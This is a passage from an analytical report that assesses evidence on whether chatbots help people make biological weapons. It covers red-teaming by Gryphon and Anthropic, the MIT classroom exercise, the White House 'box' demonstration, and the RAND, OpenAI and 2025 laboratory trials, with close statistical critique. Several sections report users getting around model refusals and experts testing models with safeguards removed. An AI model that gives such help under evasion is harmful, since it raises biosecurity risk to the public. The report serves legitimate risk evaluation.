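The first row uses the same model for both people, and the whole gap between 84% and 0.07% comes from the ability to recognise a good answer. An unreliable model could therefore be of real use to an expert and nearly worthless to a beginner. Reading down the table, better reliability adds little for the expert, who was mostly succeeding anyway, and multiplies the novice's chances about 700 times. (Six right answers are not a weapon, and the expert may have known some of them already.)

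With the developers' help, Casagrande's team used more than a dozen questions, "asked 10,000 times", to test versions that simulated how the models had performed several months or a year earlier. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande inferred that the next generation, which might arrive as early as 2024, would make fewer mistakes. He wrote that Gryphon would probably have found the risk low if it had done the study a year earlier, and that by a year after the study, models that could truly aid misuse might already be available.

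The large number of repeats made the comparison precise. A model that is right 30% of the time could easily get anywhere from one to six answers right in ten tries. With 10,000 tries, the error shrinks to about one percentage point. It is unclear from Casagrande's wording whether 10,000 was the number of tries per question or the total, but even several hundred per question would be enough to detect a substantial change. Repeating a dozen questions doesn't make them representative of everything a weapons effort requires, however.

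The two parts of his forecast have fared differently. Models did become much better at answering technical questions. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT outscored 94% of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory protocols.

The evidence is less clear on whether the next generation of models could "truly aid" misuse. Anthropic said its expert red-teamers reached mixed conclusions about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released in February 2025. Some saw better knowledge of certain aspects of weaponisation. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports a small experiment in which novices with the model did somewhat better than those without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

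### Amodei's warning to the Senate

The public first heard of this work from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at the Senate hearing of 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) wrote that some steps in causing biological harm require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could fill in the harder steps. Amodei wrote that current systems could fill in some, "but incompletely and unreliably". He expected that in two to three years, without added safeguards, there would be a substantial risk that AI could fill in all of them.

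Amodei's claim was stronger than OpenAI's. OpenAI thought the danger was that a model could help people find public information faster. Amodei described knowledge that a search would not turn up at all, which would let people do things they otherwise could not. If he was right, a test that measures hours saved would miss the main effect. But he understandably gave the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing, so no outsider could check whether the knowledge was really absent from public sources.

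The forecast was based on a "straightforward extrapolation". Amodei explained that one can roughly measure the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of the chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips grows two to five times a year, their speed doubles every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms about doubles every year. Together, these increase the power of AI systems roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over two to three years.

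That range is very wide, and it measures what goes into a model. The testimony does not convert it into how many missing steps a model could fill in. Anthropic and its experts linked the two by judgement, having seen larger models do better on their questions. The last steps might also be the hardest for a text-based system, if they depend on hands-on skill.

Amodei's written testimony warned of "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security". In person, he called the prospect "a grave threat to U.S. national security", according to Kasperowicz's *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns* (2023). He also told senators that all the officials Anthropic had briefed found the results disquieting. Senators from both parties at the hearing were also alarmed, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*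 (2023).

A day later, Anthropic published its own account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which describes more than 150 hours of testing by biosecurity experts. They used a private version of the model that lacked the public version's monitoring. The model sometimes produced expert-level knowledge, though infrequently in most areas. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than with the internet alone, and do some things they otherwise couldn't. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

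"Small today" refers to 2023 and "grave threat" to 2025 or 2026, so the two are compatible, but the first is more useful to an official. Both were judgements. Anthropic formed its view that the model was more useful than the internet before measuring this, and in the same post it listed a comparison between a model and a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run.

Officials could easily have counted this evidence more than once. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reports that Gryphon spent the 150 hours working for Anthropic. The White House briefing, the Senate testimony, the company's post and much of Casagrande's statement therefore seem to draw on one project, which Anthropic commissioned to study its own model, so the four together probably provide little more evidence than one alone.

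The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. The forecast was about models without safeguards, and companies have since added safeguards to the public ones, so ordinary use doesn't test it directly. He looks largely right about written knowledge. The evidence that he was right about "all the missing pieces" is much weaker, because the research that The New York Times describes found that chatbots help novices with some laboratory skills but not especially with the full range of work needed to make a virus.

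### An hour in a classroom at MIT

A few weeks before the hearing, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, an account of an exercise with students. The researchers wanted to know whether chatbots could help people without scientific training cause a pandemic. The senior researcher was Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer who had warned about synthetic biology for years.

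Students and instructors without graduate training in the sciences formed three groups of three or four. Each group had one hour and one computer with access to GPT-4 (limited to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models. Members could also use search engines on their own devices. The data are the reports each group gave at the end on what it had found and how hard it had been to get answers.

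In that hour, the chatbots listed four potential pandemic pathogens, explained in general terms how scientists produce such viruses, pointed to published protocols and gave advice on getting materials and outside help. Two groups got round occasional refusals, and the third met none. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists credibly identified pandemic-class agents, language models would immediately make them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

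The one-hour exercise supports only the claim that bright students with no background in biology can quickly collect an outline that an expert would recognise as sensible. The companies' safety training was supposed to prevent this, so it is fair to criticise them for it. Soice and colleagues used the result to argue that outside specialists should test new models before release.

The exercise didn't measure uplift, because no group worked without chatbots. The students could also use search engines, so it is unclear how much of the outline came from the models and how much they would have found anyway. They weren't complete novices either, since they had already heard experts lecture on biological risk in the course. They got only as far as the outline and had no time to go through a protocol with a chatbot or attempt any part of one.

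The chatbots also left out an essential requirement for one of the four viruses. Soice and colleagues point out the omission, which they could recognize because they knew the subject. Novices would have the same problem here as in Gryphon's ten tries, because to them an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one.

Soice and colleagues described their work as a "qualitative classroom exercise", without repeated prompts or detailed records. They wrote that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic, "certainly not in the course of an hour". They thought the main obstacle was that nobody had publicly identified a suitable virus.

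Despite their alarm, they judged it tolerable to reveal the weakness because none of the viruses within reach was likely to cause a pandemic, even if someone released it. The danger they warned about therefore depended on a future discovery. That may be a good reason to act early, but a reader who saw only the summary could have thought the danger already existed.

### The box at the White House

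The most famous piece of evidence from 2023 was a small black box of ingredients for a biological weapon. Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, the page for a podcast episode, reports that a man carried it into the building next to the White House in April and that the recipe had come from a chatbot. The page calls this a "stunt" that alarmed officials.

Bloomberg Law described the event in August 2024 and the New York Times in April 2026, and their accounts differ on who did what. Chemjobber (2024) reprinted a long extract from the Bloomberg Law account in *Biological weapons from AI?*, a post on a chemistry blog.

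| | Bloomberg Law, 2024 | The New York Times, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot | Claude | ChatGPT |
| Who got the advice | Casagrande | Esvelt |
| Who obtained the contents | Esvelt bought synthetic DNA | Not stated |
| Who filled the box | Casagrande | Esvelt |
| Who carried it in | Casagrande | An unnamed colleague of Esvelt's |

The accounts agree that Esvelt supplied at least part of the work, that someone else took the box to the meeting, and that its contents were unassembled. The colleague in the second version is presumably Casagrande. Both men may have consulted chatbots, in which case each newsroom heard half of the story. Outsiders would need the original conversations to know.

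An official deciding whether companies' safeguards were working would need to know which chatbot gave the advice. Gryphon was testing Claude for Anthropic at the time, through an interface without the public version's monitoring. The box illustrated what an unrestrained model can do if the advice came from that interface, or what anyone with an account could get if Esvelt used the ordinary ChatGPT.

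The two accounts also differ in how much the chatbot contributed. In Bloomberg's version, Claude suggested pathogens and gave tips on buying the materials. In the Times version, ChatGPT gave accurate instructions when Esvelt asked for help assembling a pathogen. The Times version is more impressive, but Esvelt judged the instructions accurate without anyone having carried them out.

The blogger Chemjobber wrote, "God it's easy to fool non-scientists," and thought that the synthetic DNA proved nothing and that university libraries were probably a richer source for anyone with bad intentions. The scorn is overdone, since getting the material is a necessary step in making a weapon. But Bloomberg itself reported that the contents of the box were not infectious without skilled laboratory work, which had not been done.

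### Why a demonstration persuades

A demonstration makes an abstract probability visible, but it can also make a weapon seem closer to completion than it is. A biologist looking at a dozen test tubes on a table would think of all the steps that remain, which someone who has never tried to grow a virus may overlook. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, told Semafor that each step takes different, highly trained experts, and that a model can't replicate what they learn in the laboratory.

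The box was little evidence of how much chatbots help would-be attackers. Esvelt, a genetic engineer at a leading university, could have chosen a pathogen, ordered DNA and filled some test tubes whether or not chatbots were any use. The box was therefore about equally likely whether chatbots help attackers a great deal or hardly at all. An official who considered those two possibilities equally likely before seeing it should have thought about the same afterwards.

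It should instead have changed opinions about how easily a person could buy the material, which Bloomberg reported wasn't hard to get. That is a reason to tighten checks on sales of synthetic DNA, which would be worth doing even if chatbots didn't exist. But the buyer was an MIT professor, so the purchase is weak evidence of what a stranger could buy.

The evidence would have been far stronger if someone with no scientific training had filled the same box alone. It would have been stronger still if ten novices had tried with a chatbot and ten without, and the number who succeeded in each group had been counted.

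People also see only the demonstrations that work. OpenAI said it had picked the examples in its system card to illustrate particular concerns, and experts may also be selective about the transcripts they pass to journalists. For its 2026 article, The New York Times obtained more than a dozen alarming conversations from scientists who test chatbots, but it did not report how many other conversations had produced nothing of interest.

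The Times showed the transcripts to seven specialists. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist, doubted that an amateur could do much with them and compared the task to taking apart and reassembling a Swiss watch. He did worry about experienced people using AI. The companies replied that the chats lacked the detail anyone would need to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what a person would need to act.

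They had all read the same pages. They disagreed about what a reader could do with them, and more transcripts won't resolve that.

A single example is enough for some decisions. If a company believes its model refuses a certain request, one conversation in which the model complies proves otherwise, and the company can fix the problem. Esvelt told the Times that companies can't fix problems that no expert warns them about. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that the maker of a chatbot he had tested added some safeguards afterwards, though he thought they were insufficient. Anthropic also said the 2023 tests led to changes in its training and filters. This kind of testing is quick and fairly cheap, and it finds faults that a slower study might miss.

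Finding faults in language models doesn't show how much they have increased the danger to the country. Semafor's reporter wrote in November 2023 that there wasn't yet enough evidence that the models increased the risk, especially compared with a search engine. Casagrande was far more worried, but he also saw a lack of evidence. He told the Senate forum that his red-teaming could not determine whether the knowledge was enough to enable anyone, or whether a library would have served as well. The one controlled comparison he could cite, a RAND study that Gryphon had contributed to, had used only a few teams, and he called the lack of larger comparisons "a major shortcoming".

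## What controlled comparisons measured

The missing evidence that Casagrande described was a large controlled comparison, in which researchers give some people a language model and others only the baseline tools, set both groups the same task, and compare the results. By the end of January 2024, RAND and OpenAI had each published a controlled comparison, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Both experiments were too small to show that the models of 2023 gave no help. In later trials that used the stronger models of 2025, novices made large gains on written questions and small, uncertain gains in laboratory work.

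### Planning an attack on paper

RAND published a preliminary report in October 2023. In the abstract, which Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* reproduces, RAND said only that models could generate concerning text and that the operational impact was a subject for future research. RAND announced the final results in a newsletter item, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, on 25 January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest give the full account in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*.

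The experiment had twelve main teams of three researchers, who played people planning a biological attack. Each of the four scenarios had a different kind of attacker, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model that RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and a different model, LLM B. RAND assigned the teams at random. It did not name the models, which were available in summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan.

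RAND suggested that each of these teams include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. The result therefore applies to mixed groups of researchers and provides little evidence about a lone beginner.

Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored each plan alone, discussed it together, then scored it again. The main measure, viability, combined the two kinds of score:

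viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalises lopsided plans, which makes sense because an attack needs both halves to work. A plan that scores 3 on both counts gets 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2.

| Average score of the main teams | Internet only | LLM A | LLM B | Both models together | Effect of having a model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
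| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | 3.38 | −0.75 | 0.37 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 3.38 | +0.31 | 0.41 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the models had no effect. Researchers usually call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05, and all of these are well above that. No team in either group produced a plan that the specialists rated satisfactory.

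The chat logs and interviews help explain the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought using it might have slowed them down. Another team said it had gotten the information it needed from LLM B but received the lowest score of the twelve, so people's own sense of being helped is evidently a poor measure of how much they were helped.

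RAND tested models with their safeguards on, so the results reflected those safeguards as well as the models' capabilities. This is the right way to test a product on sale, but it is a poor test of Amodei's forecast because the forecast was about models without safeguards.

### The effect of the team

RAND also added three teams to the third scenario, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but little background in biology or language models. The third was highly skilled at using language models and getting around their refusals, but had no expertise in biology or operations.

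The clearest comparison is between the three teams that used LLM B in this scenario. The main team scored 3.24, the team with operational experience 1.25 and the language-model specialists 5.24, a range of almost four points. Access to a model changed the main teams' average score by 0.22. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team appeared to matter more than access to a model.

This is probably right, though one or two teams of each type are too few to establish which skills matter. The specialists' top score is also uncertain, because only four people scored their plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The same reduction would lower their 5.24 to about 4.7, below the 5.11 that one of the main teams received.

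Skill with language models doesn't seem to explain the specialists' success. Judging by the chat logs and the team's own account, the biology in their plan came mainly from diligent reading of published research. The two teams with operational experience did badly even with a model, but no similar team worked without one, so it is unclear whether the model helped or hindered them.

### What RAND's experiment could detect

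If teams differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the model, a comparison of four teams with eight can easily miss a modest effect. The published scores are enough to calculate by how much. The variance (a measure of spread) of the viability scores was 0.340 among the four internet-only teams and 0.990 among the eight with a model, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.340/4 + 0.990/8) = 0.46.

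The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, is then −0.22 ± 2.25 × 0.46, or from 1.25 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 would raise the average plan from 3.5, where a plan needs "substantial revisions", to 4.3, where it needs "additional effort". The experiment doesn't show a gain of this size, but it can't rule one out.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledged the problem. They estimated that their sample could detect a difference of about 1.0 point, and that detecting 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Their estimate of ten times seems too low, because the required sample size scales with the inverse square of the difference to be detected, and (1.0/0.22)² is about 20.

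The researchers nevertheless concluded that planning a biological attack lay "beyond the capability frontier" of the models available in summer 2023. The scores alone can't support this, because they are compatible with the models having helped somewhat. The chat logs give it some support, because the researchers found no output in them that gave a meaningful advantage over the internet. They also wrote that their results could not rule out a risk.

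RAND made a stronger claim in its public summary, stating that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024), who quoted the statement in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought it might overstate the results because RAND had studied only planning. He added that the plans may have fallen short for different reasons, and that systematically comparing their content could help identify ways to reduce the risk.

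### Casagrande's account of the same experiment

On 6 December 2023, seven weeks before RAND announced the final results, Casagrande described the experiment in his statement to the Senate forum. He wrote that teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than teams without one, but that the teams did not differ significantly on the scientific side. He called the finding preliminary because so few teams had taken part.

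The final report's findings match his view of the science but not of the operations. Teams with a model scored 0.31 points higher on operational feasibility, but the p-value was 0.41, so the difference could easily be chance.

Casagrande's firm, Gryphon, helped design and run the experiment, and supplied 18 of the 45 researchers on the teams and two of the eight scorers. The final report doesn't mention his claim or any change in a result. It offers some clues about why the two accounts differ, but doesn't settle the question.

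Casagrande wrote of teams with "a frontier LLM", in the singular, and most likely meant LLM A. The team with LLM A beat the internet-only team on operational feasibility in three scenarios and tied in the fourth. The average gain was 0.88 points (p = 0.14). LLM B's teams did slightly worse than the internet-only teams, so averaging the two models removes most of the gain. If Casagrande did mean LLM A and used "significantly" in its everyday sense, his sentence describes LLM A's results fairly well.

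He may instead have seen the scores the specialists gave each plan before they discussed it. They rated the plans again afterward, and an analysis of the first scores could have come out differently. But the report says that they mostly agreed from the start and changed their scores only modestly, so this explanation is weaker.

The p-value also depends on the choice of statistical test. Mouton and colleagues compared the groups' average scores, although some scenarios were harder than others. Comparing LLM A's team with the internet-only team within each scenario gives gains of 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5 points and lowers the p-value to about 0.10. This is the most favorable reasonable test of the December claim, and the result is still not statistically significant.

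An official who had relied on Casagrande's statement should have dropped the word "significantly" in January. But the result didn't show that LLM A gave no operational help, because the 95% interval for its effect runs from about half a point worse to 2.3 points better. The source of the gain is also unclear, since the chat logs don't show that it came from anything the model supplied, and one of the high-scoring teams had avoided the hardest biology and concentrated on operations.

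### Finding information alone

OpenAI's experiment, published on 31 January 2024, had more people and a narrower task. Fifty participants were biology experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet.

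Participants worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat, from initial idea to release. Gryphon wrote the tasks and based each on a different organism and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a real plan. Participants had five hours and typically took about three. Experts who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether they included the key steps) and completeness (whether they included the necessary details).

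| Average gain with GPT-4, on a ten-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". The completeness scores may overstate how much the model helped, because a chatbot writes down everything, while a person who has found a detail may not record it.

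In the controlled comparison, GPT-4 did not save time, although its testers in 2022 and 2023 had reported savings of several hours. Both findings can be true, because the tasks in the comparison were too short for anyone to save hours on them. Still, the comparison does not support the testers' impression.

Experts and students used different models, so the figures can't establish that experts gain more, though they seem to show it. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25.

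In its analysis, OpenAI ran a separate test for each measure, each task and each group of participants. With five measures, five tasks and two groups, that makes 50 tests. If GPT-4 had no effect at all and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual threshold would be

1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92, or 92%.

A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 50 tests, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.001. This protects against false alarms but makes real effects much harder to detect. With 25 people in each half of a group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations at the ordinary one-sided threshold. At the stricter threshold, the effect must be about 1.1 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.8 large.

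Walsh reported that critics objected to the correction, arguing that the result would have been significant without it. OpenAI largely conceded the point in its report, writing in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if the company had tested only total accuracy and so had not needed to correct for multiple tests. OpenAI also argued that the standard methods guard against false positives, whereas false negatives are the greater concern for a warning system.

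Whether the correction was right depends on what OpenAI had planned to test. No correction is needed if researchers name total accuracy as the one result that matters before seeing any data. If they choose it afterwards from dozens of possible results, they need a correction, because with that many to choose from they can find something significant in almost any experiment. The correction doesn't change the experts' estimated gain of 0.88 points, only whether it counts as statistically significant. Officials would have learned more from a range around the estimate.

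Judging how much danger 0.88 points represents is harder. OpenAI tried to do so by counting the people who scored at least 8 out of 10. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences weren't significant. The company admitted that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

Walsh also criticised the scoring. Anyone who missed an early step got no credit for the later ones in that category, so a person who knew nearly everything could score about the same as one who knew nothing. OpenAI defended this by saying that failing at a basic step would stop the real work too. That is reasonable for measuring success, but it discards information about partial progress that a small study needs. Walsh's complaint that OpenAI had used only one threat scenario doesn't match the company's description of its five tasks, although five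 is still a small number.

OpenAI suggested that it might have seen some improvement where RAND saw none because it used a larger sample and a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse requests. The two results don't conflict much, since RAND's interval includes a modest gain. The studies also weren't fully independent, since Gryphon worked on both and Casagrande co-wrote OpenAI's report.

### Large gains on a screen

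By 2025 the models were far better at biology, and gains on written tasks were no longer hard to detect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems that they solved on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

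Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, an increase of about three and a half times. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes novices with models as "4.16×" more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, meaning correct answers divided by incorrect ones. Its 95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect. Experts using only the internet also tried four of the problem sets, and novices with models beat them on three.

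Models brought no gain on only one problem set, where novices scored 0.58 without them and 0.53 with them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect that much of the models' usual advantage comes from finding the right source. They had also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, which may have affected the scores. If they are right about sources, the uplift on the other tasks would be smaller for people who search well or already have the right documents.

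Models working alone often did better than novices who used them, so the novices must sometimes have ignored good answers or made them worse. An experiment with people measures what those people get out of a model in the time available, and more skilled users could get more.

Only 57 people took part, and ten of them did all the multiple-choice and short written tasks. Repeated answers from the same ten people are better evidence about those people than about novices in general. Nobody had to do laboratory work.

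### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest test of practical work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. All participants first had four hours of training in using language models.

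Participants then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks used harmless materials and required skills like those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose supplies from a list that included useless ones. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Staff checked each sample against fixed criteria without knowing which group it came from.

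Before the trial began, the researchers decided that the main result would be whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, against 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. This difference is too small to show that the models were a disadvantage, because one more success in the group with models would have made the rates practically equal, and two more would have put that group ahead.

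The success rate of the group with models was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The ends of that interval correspond to about 1 and about 13 successes among the 77 people with models. The trial is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters, more than doubling it, or having any effect in between.

The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because far fewer people finished, the trial lost most of its statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues calculated the remaining power for two possible effects.

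| If models multiplied the odds of success by | Expected successes among the 77 people with models | Chance that the trial would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 or 10 | 36% |
| 3 | 13 | 73% |

A trial like this would miss a true doubling of the odds 64% of the time. Suppose an official starts out thinking that "no effect" and "doubled odds" are equally likely, and hears only that the result was not significant. That news had about a 95% chance of arriving if models have no effect and a 64% chance if they double the odds. The official should now put the probability of no effect at

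0.95 / (0.95 + 0.64) = 0.60, or 60%.

That is a small step from 50%. The actual counts of 4 and 5 justify a somewhat larger step, to about 70%, because the group with models did slightly worse. Nine people are far too few to justify near certainty. The same reasoning applies to RAND's twelve teams.

### Partial progress in the laboratory

Because so few people finished, the results for individual steps are more informative. In the cell-growing task, 53 of 77 people with models succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 without (p = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable because attendance was partly up to the participants, and people who stay to the end of a trial may differ from those who leave.

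Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the basic pipetting test into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the control group had completed the step. These 21 results are not independent, because participants had to complete earlier steps to reach later ones and the same people are counted at every step. The pattern still suggests that models helped people start the tasks and get further in them.

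The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model to estimate the effect on a "typical" task of this kind. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. (Its upper end matches that of the earlier interval only by coincidence.) For a task that 30% of novices complete with the internet alone, the estimate implies that 43% would complete it with language models, with an interval of 22% to 79%.

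In the statistical model, the probability that language models help at all is 85.5%. This is the trial's best evidence of uplift, but it deserves less weight than a planned analysis because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people finished. Their summary, that models "did not substantially increase" the completion of complex procedures, describes what happened in the trial, but it would go too far as a claim about what models can do, since a gain of two and a half times would be substantial.

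The researchers estimated a 1.32-fold gain over the sequence of three tasks. Gains of 1.4-fold on each task would multiply to about 2.7-fold if the tasks were independent. The estimate is lower because a capable person tends to pass several of the tasks, and because the internet group had more successes on DNA assembly. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies for that task. People with models placed their first orders sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

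Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. This makes sense if much of the difficulty lies in manual skill and visual judgment, because a video shows what a healthy dish of cells looks like. People with access to models also found them less useful in week eight than in week two, and the heaviest users did no better at growing cells than the lightest.

The internet group's results bear on the older argument about tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, but 55% of novices managed it without a teacher or a model. The barrier was lower than expected even without AI, at least for these people, half of whom studied biological subjects. But DNA assembly and virus production were harder than the researchers had predicted.

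The laboratory also removed obstacles that novices would usually face. Participants didn't have to find a building, buy equipment, obtain materials or hide what they were doing, and they did the tasks separately, not as parts of one project. People who succeeded there might fail elsewhere. But participants had only eight weeks, and a determined person could keep trying for longer.

The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, and staff of several developers helped with the design. The companies had an interest in a reassuring result, but the team registered its main test in advance, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. These precautions made it hard to skew the result.

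In a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees without laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that 3 of the 5 with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with 1 of the 5 with only the internet. This threefold gain is larger than any Hong and colleagues saw, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about 26% of the time. With five people in each group, the gap would have to be at least four people to be statistically significant.

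The report says that 3 of the 5 people in the internet group had succeeded after two attempts, but it counts one success at the first attempt and one more at the second, which makes 2. Staff also helped people who got stuck. The Los Alamos researchers argue that studies like theirs should not rest on significance tests at all, and should record where people fail and why. For instance, they found that an earlier version of ChatGPT with video and audio kept giving volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Observations like this show how a model helps or misleads people, but they don't measure how often it does so.

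### Small trials by the developers

Some developers run their own trials before releasing a model. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 with novices and found notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons. This contributed to its decision in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 rules. Some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants, and each developer trial typically tested a single model, whereas a real user could compare answers from several.

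Developers and researchers also test models without human participants, which is quicker. For example, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that seven AI agents could take the first steps in operating specialised biological software. This might reduce the expertise needed to use such software, but the test couldn't measure by how much because it had no comparison group of people working unaided.

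A trial of ten people is too small to estimate uplift well, but it can justify a precaution. Anthropic may have added some unnecessary safeguards in response to a false alarm, but if the uplift was real, waiting for statistical significance would have led it to release the model with too few. To learn how far language models have raised the national risk, a government has to estimate the size of the effect, which requires hundreds of participants and tasks that a fair number of them can finish.

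## Who is able to judge: the problem of finding and combining experts

Nobody had run a trial with hundreds of participants in 2023, so officials turned to experts. A large trial would still have needed experts to pick tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, score the answers, and judge how worrying a gain of 0.88 points out of ten is.

### What a judge would need to know

A good judge of uplift would know what language models can do and how quickly they are improving, which laboratory steps tend to fail, how past weapons programmes went wrong, and how attackers behave. Many people know one of these subjects well, but very few know all four.

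Ignorance of one subject can spoil an otherwise careful estimate. Suppose a biologist's estimate of how many people could make a pathogen is 2 times too high, and their guess at the share who would try is 10 times too high. Multiplying the two gives an expected number of attempts that is 20 times too high, mostly because of the guess about who would try, the subject the biologist knows least about.

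In a note, Mouton and colleagues describe the eight people who scored RAND's planning experiment: two RAND researchers, two people affiliated with Gryphon, two who worked in biotechnology investment, a retired senior military officer and someone serving in a campus police department. Six had doctorates. This is a sensible mix, but nothing in the note indicates that any of them had experience of a real weapons programme.

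When Ian Hogarth became chair of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023, its parent department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher in advanced AI, who had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce said in its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) that it had a team of AI researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience. Hogarth was also using the report to recruit, so he had reason to sound upbeat. Even so, money and effort could evidently fix the shortage of AI researchers, though those researchers did not necessarily know anything about viruses or terrorists.

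Few people are able to judge these risks. Luca Righetti, who wrote GovAI's estimate of the risk from lone attackers, thanks Casagrande, Esvelt, Sandbrink, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Kuhn and Ella Guest, who co-wrote RAND's final report. He deserves credit for consulting people who disagree with each other. But an official who reads four reports with similar conclusions may be getting the views of the same small group each time.

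Scientists and intelligence analysts had trouble working together long before chatbots. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, analysts who assess biological threats have only limited, ad hoc contact with science advisers and almost none with social scientists. A PRI article (2016) about bird flu research included the same complaint. According to the article, social scientists are needed because they study what terrorists want and can do, and why scientific experiments are hard to repeat.

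### Clearances, contracts and unpublished reasoning

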